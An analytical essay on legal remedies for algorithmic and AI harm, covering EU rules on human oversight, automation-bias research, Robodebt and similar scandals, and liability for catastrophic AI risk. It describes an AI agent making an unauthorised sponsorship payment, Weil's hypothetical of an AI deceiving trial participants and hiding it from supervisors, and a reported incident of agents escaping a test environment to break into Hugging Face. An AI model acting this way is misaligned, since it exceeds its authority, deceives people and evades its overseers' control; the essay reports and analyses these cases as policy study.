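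### Harm to society, and rights that belong to individuals

Even when people want to correct a system, the law may not give them a way to do so. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. If police use a face recognition program that often misidentifies people of colour, each person they wrongly stop suffers individual harm, and the collective harm is the sum of these cases. Societal harm is damage to the interest that everyone, including people the program never scans, has in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

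Smuha's legal point holds even if this is only a sum of very small individual harms. Most European remedies require a person to show that their own rights were breached, and Smuha gives three reasons why such a person may never come forward. People often don't know that an algorithm affected them, or can't prove it. The harm to each may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. Some consent to the practice because it benefits them, although it also has consequences for others. For example, a borrower who likes an instant answer has no reason to complain that the bank is losing the staff who could have judged the application.

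Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) found the same gap from a trade policy perspective. Its *Collective Societal Risks* describes how ranking, recommendation and nudging can change markets and behaviour over time even though each system is lawful. EU rules mostly respond to illegality, identifiable incidents or clear harm to individuals, none of which these effects involve. The agency wants regulators to have better data and to enforce existing law more firmly, without new legislation.

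Smuha would go further and borrow from environmental law, which deals with a similar problem. One factory's smoke may not noticeably harm any particular neighbour, so European law doesn't rely only on neighbours who sue. Developers of large projects must assess the environmental effects in advance and let the public comment. A European agency publishes independent environmental data. People can demand information from authorities and, in some cases, challenge decisions in court without proving personal injury. Smuha proposes equivalents for AI. A public body wanting to automate decisions would publish an assessment of the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before buying the system.

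These tools apply before harm occurs and don't depend on finding a victim, but they are hard to use here because the rule of law can't be measured the way lead in a river can. Some signs of lost control can still be counted. An agency could report how often staff depart from the software's output, how many employees could still decide a case without it, and how long the office could operate if the software were switched off. None of these figures would be conclusive, but a steady fall over ten years would give officials a reason to investigate.

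### What European law requires

The nearest thing to a general right to human review is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards of its own.

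The word "solely" weakens the rule, because a company might avoid it by having an employee approve every result. The Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA judgment partly closed this gap by treating some credit scores as automated decisions in themselves. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA refused to tell her how it had weighted her data and argued that the decision was the lender's. If the court had agreed, she would have had no effective remedy, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

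Article 22 usually operates after a decision, when one person complains, while Article 14 of the AI Act applies earlier, when a system is designed. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess welfare claims or creditworthiness, to design them for effective human oversight. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on software's recommendations. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

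Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported these dates after Parliament and Council had both endorsed them.

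Article 22 may also become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the test of when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. At present, a lender may struggle to show that automation is necessary if its staff could easily make the decision. Under the proposal, it would no longer matter that a person could have decided. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could then justify automation by designing its service around it. She works for a digital rights group that campaigns against the proposal, but her reading seems right. The change would also remove one of the few legal incentives to keep staff who can make these decisions without the software.

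The proposal is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the GDPR changes on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has its own position, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Britain has already loosened its version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant decisions to be fully automated on any ordinary legal ground, as long as people can still ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

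### Whether reviewers catch errors

All these rules assume that a human reviewer will notice when the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can make matters worse, because a nominal reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and gives the agency someone to blame.

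A medical experiment shows how large the effect can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy also fell, from 82% to about 45%.

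Training may not prevent it either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors were randomly divided into two groups, and both groups worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Those who received sound advice throughout scored 85% on average, while those who received deliberately flawed advice in three of the cases scored 73%.

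Other evidence is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave child protection staff some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They could judge the score against information from the telephone call that reported the child, and this suggests that reviewers do best when they have information that the software lacks. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reported that participants in Dutch experiments, including more than 1,300 civil servants, followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's.

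Many officials lack the information and time to review a system's output properly. In *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, Smuha (2024) explains that they seldom depart from the output because they have targets for closing cases, they often don't know how the system works, and its mathematics makes it seem authoritative. They may also have to give written reasons for departing from the output, but not for following it. Some faults are also invisible in a single case. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for disabled adults, and it gave some of them $8,095 less if they had an additional neurological impairment. Anyone who read the formula could see that this was absurd, but an official who saw only the final budget might not have suspected an error.

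Danaher argues that nobody can properly review software that nobody understands. If only experts understand it, courts and citizens have to trust them, which gives a small group power over public decisions. Better working conditions for reviewers wouldn't solve this problem.

Review can also introduce mistakes. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but wrongly changes 3% of its correct decisions:

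| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 394 |
| 5.7% | 570 | 568 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,240 |

On these assumptions, review helps only when the software is wrong more than about 5.7% of the time. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, although wrongly stopping someone's income is usually worse than wrongly paying it for another month. Still, the result is consistent with the experimental evidence. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the software and to hurt where the software was better.

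The last row of the table matters most for preventing catastrophes. Software that normally works well can suddenly become much worse, for example after a faulty update, and human review is then most valuable. But long reliance on good software may leave reviewers unprepared. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The 19 experienced doctors in the study found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was not a randomised trial, so a heavier workload or different patients may explain part of the fall.

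People may also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. Together, these studies support the second premise for individual skills over weeks or months, but nobody has followed a whole agency for fifteen years.

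Organisations can reduce both problems. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often to keep the skill. A benefits agency could similarly plant wrong decisions among those its reviewers see and have staff decide some cases without the software. Because these measures take time from ordinary work, organisations are unlikely to adopt them under a law that demands only "human oversight".

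### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency removes human checks and the remaining reviews apply to one case at a time. Centrelink, the agency that pays welfare benefits, had long compared the income that recipients reported every two weeks with the annual income in tax records. When the figures differed, an official would investigate and might ask the employer for payslips. The government began to drop these investigations in July 2015, and from 2016 an online system automated most of the process. Officials had investigated about 20,000 cases a year. The new system could start that many in a week, so investigating each one in the old way would have required about 50 times as many staff.

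If a recipient didn't supply payslips, which could be years old, the system spread their annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits in the other half, when she earned nothing. Suppose also that the benefit was A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

| | Real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
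| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit on that income | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit received | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The student reported everything honestly and owed nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose income never changes, but people on benefits often have casual or seasonal jobs, so the method was least accurate for the people Centrelink applied it to. It also broke the law, which required Centrelink to use the income a person actually received in each fortnight.

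Officials had warnings from the start. In late 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, yet the proposal that reached ministers stated that no change in the law was necessary. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, decided in five cases that averaging could not prove a debt. Centrelink accepted the result for those five people and did not appeal, but it kept using averaging. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't learn of them. In 2018 a private law firm told the government in draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the government never asked for the final version.

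A right to human review would probably have changed little. Recipients could already ask Centrelink to reconsider a debt, but a reviewer who followed the agency's policy would have averaged the income again. Those who appealed to the tribunal could win, but the decision applied only to their own case. Smuha's three obstacles were all present in some form. Most recipients didn't know that the calculation was unlawful, and for many the debt was too small to justify a lawsuit. Others agreed to pay because they trusted the government or were afraid of it.

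Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid, which provides free legal help, eventually ended the scheme. Their first client, a nurse named Madeleine Masterton, sued in February 2019. Centrelink then cancelled her debt, which left the court with much less to decide, so the lawyers continued with a second client, Deanna Amato. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November, more than four years after the scheme began, the government stopped relying on averaging alone and accepted a court declaration that Amato's debt was unlawful.

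By then it had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment in a class action. The government agreed to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation, which is less than A$300 for each person who had paid, before legal costs. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Its evidence about what officials had known helped victims reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

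### How long correction takes

Two other public scandals lasted longer than Robodebt, although neither required advanced AI:

| Case | Start | Important warning | Correction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English exam grades | August 2020 | Protests the same week | Government withdrew the grades | 4 days |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Tribunal decisions, 2017 | Government stopped averaging, November 2019 | More than 4 years |
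| Dutch childcare benefits | Stricter enforcement from 2013 | Ombudsman's report, 2017 | Highest administrative court changed its reading of the law, October 2019 | About 6 years |
| Horizon | National introduction from 1999 | Press investigation, 2009 | High Court found the system unreliable, December 2019 | About 20 years |

The Dutch tax authority took a harder line on childcare benefits after it discovered a fraud in 2013. The software it used to select risky applications for inspection treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. As Smuha describes, officials read the law as "all or nothing", so a parent who could not prove some of the hours or contributions had to repay the whole year's benefit. Software influenced whom officials investigated, but people decided how harshly to treat them. Judges reviewed these cases and for years didn't correct them, because they accepted the same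 mistaken reading of the law. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The British Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in thousands of branches. When Horizon showed missing money, the Post Office held the branch manager responsible and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people, many in cases brought by the Post Office. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and only the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could have provided that evidence. Many managers said the Post Office had told them that nobody else was having such problems.

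Victims' isolation probably explains much of the difference in time. The exam students knew within hours that thousands of others had the same complaint. Robodebt's victims had to find one another, and the branch managers in the Horizon case needed about ten years to organise. A requirement to publish how many complaints were made, what share succeeded and why would have helped in all three slower cases. For example, publishing Carney's first decision in 2017 could have alerted every recipient whose debt had been calculated by averaging income.

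## Liability for catastrophic harm

Robodebt's victims received compensation years after the harm, but the prospect of paying compensation can also prevent harm, because a firm that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to take precautions. Liability doesn't require legislators to know which precautions work, and courts can apply old rules to a technology that no statute mentions. But after a catastrophe a firm may pay only a tiny part of the loss, which weakens its incentive to prevent one.

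### When a precaution is worth the money

A firm that cares only about money will take a precaution if

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *q* × min(*H*, *A*)

Here *c* is the yearly cost of the precaution, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the yearly chances of the harm without it and with it, and *q* is the chance that the victims win a judgment and collect the money. The last term is the smaller of the harm, *H*, and the firm's assets, *A*, because a firm can't pay more than it has.

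Suppose a developer could spend $50 million a year to cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Society gains $500 million a year in expectation, ten times the cost. But if the developer has $10 billion in assets, it saves at most $5 million a year in expected liability, so it declines. The result changes only for a much richer firm:

| Developer's assets | Most it can save each year | Takes the $50m precaution? |
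|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $5m | No |
| $50bn | $25m | No |
| $100bn | $50m | Breaks even |
| $1tn | $500m | Yes |

These figures assume that victims always win and collect. If they do so only a quarter of the time, the developer needs $400 billion in assets to break even. Real firms have other reasons to be careful, such as their reputation and their employees' consciences, but those reasons would exist without liability law.

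### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. In a 1986 article, the economist Steven Shavell showed that under strict liability such firms take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity, because other people bear part of its cost.

Judgment-proofness weakens the incentive for some precautions more than for others. A developer with $10 billion loses everything whether it causes a loss of $20 billion or $1 trillion, so it gains nothing from a measure that would turn the larger disaster into the smaller one. Many of the safeguards against correlated failure and chain reactions, such as staged release, fallback systems and automatic halts, limit the size of a failure more than they reduce its probability.

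*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes testing whether an AI company is judgment-proof by whether it could pay about $20 billion, roughly the amount that insurers could cover. Alphabet, Google's parent company, would pass, since it made about $100 billion in profit in 2024. But a company can pass this test and still be unable to pay a tenth of a trillion-dollar loss.

Compulsory insurance is one common reply. Another is negligence liability, which Shavell himself found can deter a judgment-proof firm better than strict liability. Under strict liability, the precaution in the example only halves the developer's expected payments, from $10 million to $5 million. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution has behaved reasonably and owes nothing, so it saves the full $10 million. A developer would then break even on the precaution with $50 billion in assets instead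 of $100 billion. This advantage disappears if the court makes a careless developer pay only for losses that the precaution would have prevented. It also depends on the court knowing which precaution was reasonable.

### Causation across several companies

A victim normally has to show that the defendant caused the harm. That can be difficult when one company trained a model, another adapted it, a third built an agent on it and a fourth deployed the agent.

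*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a small case of this kind. A man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. He had authorised the search but not the payment, and the developer could not have predicted this particular deal. Yao proposes examining the log of the exchange to find the step at which the agent departed from the user's task. The user bears more of the responsibility if he approved the plan, while the developer bears more if the agent changed course without asking.

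Logs help most when a single agent caused the damage. In a chain reaction, they may show that each program behaved sensibly, as the two booksellers' programs did. Correlated failures are often easier to trace. For example, investigators found that a single CrowdStrike file had crashed millions of computers.

The law can also relieve victims of the need to divide responsibility. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible companies, which can then ask the others for their shares. If three developers cause $300 million of harm and the one with 60% of the responsibility is bankrupt, the victims can still recover everything from the other two. But a wealthy company responsible for 10% of the harm may pay far more than its share, which could discourage it from supplying models to small firms.

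### Foreseeability

Negligence covers only harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Yao points out that neither a developer nor a user can predict the exact steps by which an agent will do harm. Some scholars reply that courts should ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable. Anyone could predict that an agent with access to email might make promises its user didn't want, even if nobody could have predicted the Davos sponsorship. Yao accepts that this reply establishes a duty of care but doubts that it shows how to divide the blame.

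Strict liability only partly solves the problem. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) explains that the law imposes strict liability on people because they create a source of danger they can control, which presupposes that someone can recognise the danger. For example, a tiger keeper is liable if a tiger bites a visitor, but probably not if the visitor trips over a sleeping tiger. A true "black swan", in the sense discussed earlier, might therefore escape both rules.

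Yao reports that under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability just by showing that the system acted autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case.

### Lost income and contract terms

American courts usually refuse negligence claims for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or damage to the claimant's property. If a careless company cuts off a city's electricity, a shop can claim for a burnt-out freezer but generally not for a day's lost sales. Judges fear that one mistake could otherwise make a company liable to almost everyone. Another reason for the rule is that private losses can exceed the loss to society, because customers may buy the same goods elsewhere or the next day.

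The rule matters a great deal here because failures of widely used software often cause lost income without damaging property. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan proposes that courts make an exception and allow claims for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, for example by committing fraud. The exception would cover an agent that invents debts and collects them, but not a faulty update, which resembles no human crime. It would therefore exclude most of the losses from an accident like CrowdStrike's.

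CrowdStrike's contracts may also limit how much its customers can recover. Delta Air Lines claims the outage cost it about $500 million, but CrowdStrike has said their contract caps its liability in the single-digit millions. In 2025 a Georgia judge allowed most of Delta's lawsuit to proceed, including a claim of gross negligence, a serious form of carelessness to which such caps often don't apply.

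A contract between two companies can't take away a stranger's right to sue, but it can change which company pays. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues that AI developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the underlying model. It wants legislatures to declare such terms void. This would make a real difference for ordinary harm but matter less for a catastrophe, because a start-up that has promised to repay a developer's damages can repay only what it owns. If the start-up has $10 million, the developer still bears the rest of a $5 billion judgment.

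### Weil's proposal for near misses

Nobody could claim damages for human extinction, and a lesser collapse could still stop the courts from working. In either case, *q* in the formula is zero, so liability for the disaster itself gives the developer no reason to prevent it.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the best-known answer, which is to make developers pay earlier, when their systems do smaller harm. His plan combines strict liability with punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss). Courts would award punitive damages when a system has caused harm that its developer can pay for, in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

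Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, an expected loss of $10 million a year. It also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a near miss. If the court awards $1 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, the developer's expected payment is also $10 million a year. The developer then bears the cost of the catastrophic risk even if no catastrophe has happened, and it can pay each award.

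*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives a fuller example. An AI system running a drug trial can't find enough willing participants, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, causing $100,000 of harm to each. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. But if only one such system in ten would reveal its fault by causing harm small enough that someone could still sue, punitive damages would have to total $20 billion to make developers bear the whole risk.

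The plan therefore needs near misses to be common. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, estimates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harm 1,000 times larger than the largest insurable loss. With only 10, they probably can't deter the worst risks. The first example shows why:

| Near misses per catastrophe | Yearly chance of a near miss | Award needed each time |
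|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $1bn |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | $10bn |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | $100bn |

The developer with $10 billion would be judgment-proof again in the last row.

### Objections to the proposal

Existing law on punitive damages is a serious obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness, as Weil acknowledges, though he thinks state courts or legislatures could change that. Constitutional limits are harder to change. In 2003 the US Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and Weil's example is an award of 200 times. His idea isn't hopeless, because a decade earlier the Court had upheld an award of 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But that defendant had acted in bad faith. A legislature might find it easier to defend a civil penalty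 paid to the state, which would also avoid giving each claimant a windfall of $20 million.

Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If one jury put it at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, their awards in the first example would be $1 billion and $10 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes its estimate after a particular system has failed in a particular way. That is a fair answer to people who prefer agency regulation, but a mistaken award can bankrupt a company, whereas a regulator can correct a mistaken estimate the following year.

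Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. In the first example, a developer that halves the chance of a near miss by suppressing minor incidents halves its expected payments, unless the court doubles the award. Weil concedes this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online post and discussion. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest measures against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. This limit is sound in principle, but a court would need to know a great deal about AI safety to apply it.

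Ramakrishnan worries that liability encourages secrecy. Governments depend on AI developers to discover and report new dangers, but the threat of liability discourages developers from looking for them. Under negligence law, a victim can use an engineer's memo warning of a danger to help prove that the company could have foreseen it. Weil's rule would remove some of that problem, since fault would no longer matter, but a memo that estimated the chance of a catastrophe could become the basis for a billion-dollar award. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and that governments or neutral experts must have the power to check developers' work in advance.

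The two scholars also disagree about how the law should account for AI's benefits. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, the model will refuse too often, because the developer doesn't profit from most of the good the answers do. A negligence rule avoids this because the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified. Weil would have governments subsidise useful AI instead. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same incentive to refuse that question, and that nobody could administer a subsidy precise enough to fix this.

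Weil makes a good argument in reply that when nobody yet knows how to make a powerful system safe, only strict liability gives its developer a financial reason to invent better precautions or to wait. A court in a negligence case asks whether the developer took well-established precautions, much as it asks whether a driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A developer can therefore follow every established practice, release the system and owe nothing. This argument is weaker for the everyday harms in Ramakrishnan's examples than for the disasters in Weil's, where a developer's private estimate of the benefits deserves less trust. A legislature could keep negligence for ordinary uses of a model and add a stricter rule for a short list of extreme harms.

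Neither rule covers cumulative harm. Weil accepts that nobody could sue over election interference, or over a release that leads competitors to rush. Nor could anyone claim damages because a benefits agency had slowly lost the staff who could overrule its software. Governments are also often immune from lawsuits. Taxpayers paid when Australia settled the Robodebt claims, and Weil notes that officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.

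### American law on dangerous activities and defective products

Strict liability applies in the United States to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Weil thinks courts should extend it to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands. Ramakrishnan doubts that they will. Courts have usually applied the rule to people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell them, so a gun maker isn't strictly liable for a shooting. They also consider whether an activity is uncommon. The most recent *Restatement*, a summary of case law that many judges follow, excludes any activity in common use, and more companies will soon be able to build models with dangerous abilities.

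Legislatures can ignore these precedents, but they would still have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack a power grid on its own with models that can only find flaws in sophisticated or simple code. These abilities differ in degree, and he argues that a court could draw the line only by weighing risks and benefits, as in a negligence case. A statute that specifies an amount of harm avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't have to list abilities.

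Some victims have a better chance with a product liability claim, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if the victim can't prove carelessness. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide in which a federal court in Florida allowed such a claim against a chatbot developer to proceed in 2025. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the case.

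Strict liability for defective products does not always apply regardless of care. If a factory leaves a bolt out of one car, the maker is liable even if it was careful. If every car has the same weak brakes, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the maker was careful. A fault in an AI model usually appears in every copy, so it is more like the weak brakes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes true strict liability for physical harm as possible and perhaps desirable, but notes that the law in most fields has moved in another direction.

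### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has gone further to protect individual consumers. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become a “Product”* (2026), the directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

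Several provisions deal with the obstacles above. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they can presume that the product was defective. A company remains liable for faults that its updates introduce, and a hacker's involvement doesn't reduce what it owes. It can't use a contract to avoid liability to the injured person. The 1985 law let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items, at no less than €70 million. The new law drops that option, which matters when one product can injure thousands of people.

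But only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a hospital or bank can't use it to recover its own losses. It still doesn't cover purely economic loss or damage to property that people use only for their work. A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence. The directive would therefore help the families of people killed by a faulty medical program, but a day-long failure of payments would produce few valid claims.

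A directive works through national law, so each member state had to pass its own version by 9 December. Where a government is late, victims can't normally rely on the new rules against a private company and would have to sue under the old ones in the meantime.

The European Commission had planned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Its 2022 proposal would have had courts sometimes presume a causal link between a defendant's carelessness and an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. In October 2026, lawmakers in the European Parliament disagreed over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Britain may follow the product rules instead. Its Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 to treat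 software and AI as products and expects to report in late 2027.

### Bills to widen or limit liability

American politicians have proposed changes in both directions. The strictest text is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for any of these results:

- 100 or more deaths;
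- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The bill would count deaths, injuries and damage that add up over twelve months, so it avoids the "single incident" condition in California's SB 53. Everyone who contributed to the model as a frontier developer would be jointly liable, including companies that exercise daily control over its development. Passive investors and independent deployers would not be liable under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them. Someone who publishes a model for anyone to copy would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years.

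The bill solves many problems of proof but does little about developers being judgment-proof. It applies only to disasters above its thresholds, which developers are least able to pay for, and it does not provide punitive damages for near misses. In the example at the start of this section, the developer with $10 billion would still save at most $5 million by taking the precaution, so it would decline. Weil's plan does almost the reverse, since it collects damages from smaller incidents.

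Another approach copies the liability rules for nuclear power. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the liability of nuclear operators and requires them to insure up to the limit. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar rule for frontier AI developers, who would be strictly and exclusively liable up to a cap. It argues that a cap weakens deterrence only a little because a company's solvency already limits what it can pay. That is right if the cap is at least as large as the company's assets, but a lower cap would weaken deterrence further. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. He also says that nobody knows how to make the most capable AI systems safe, whereas engineers do know how to make a nuclear plant safe.

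Most bills in Congress would extend more familiar rules. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products. A deployer could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A victim could therefore still sue the deployer when the developer has no money. A Senate draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would instead impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In October 2026 Representative Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

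Some state proposals are stricter but narrower. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a bill that would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they took all reasonable care. The bill would not protect anyone other than users, and neither house had passed it when the article appeared.

*Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) reports that the legislative framework the White House published in March 2026 recommends that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully. The framework also urges Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits, according to The Fulcrum, a news site. The concern is reasonable, since a developer can't control every customer. But customer misuse is one of the main ways a model could cause a catastrophe involving weapons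 or cyberattacks, and developers are often the only ones who can build in safeguards. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, argues for federal limits on different grounds, saying that conflicting state rules would hurt small developers and that the norms of AI are too new for tort law. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) disputes this argument.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents created by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a testing environment and reached the internet, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). This case lacks some of the usual obstacles to liability. OpenAI was both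 developer and deployer, so causation is fairly simple. Because no customer had misused the model, the White House's proposed limit on liability would not protect the company.

Hawley held a Senate hearing on the incident and then proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act with Senator Chris Murphy. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the federal anti-hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. The threat of prison is one way to deter executives of a judgment-proof company, because bankruptcy doesn't protect them from it.

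The outcome would differ widely between the rules:

| Rule | Who might owe what | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI pays Hugging Face for damage to its systems | Proof that the containment was careless |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Same, without proof of carelessness | No established precedent for AI testing |
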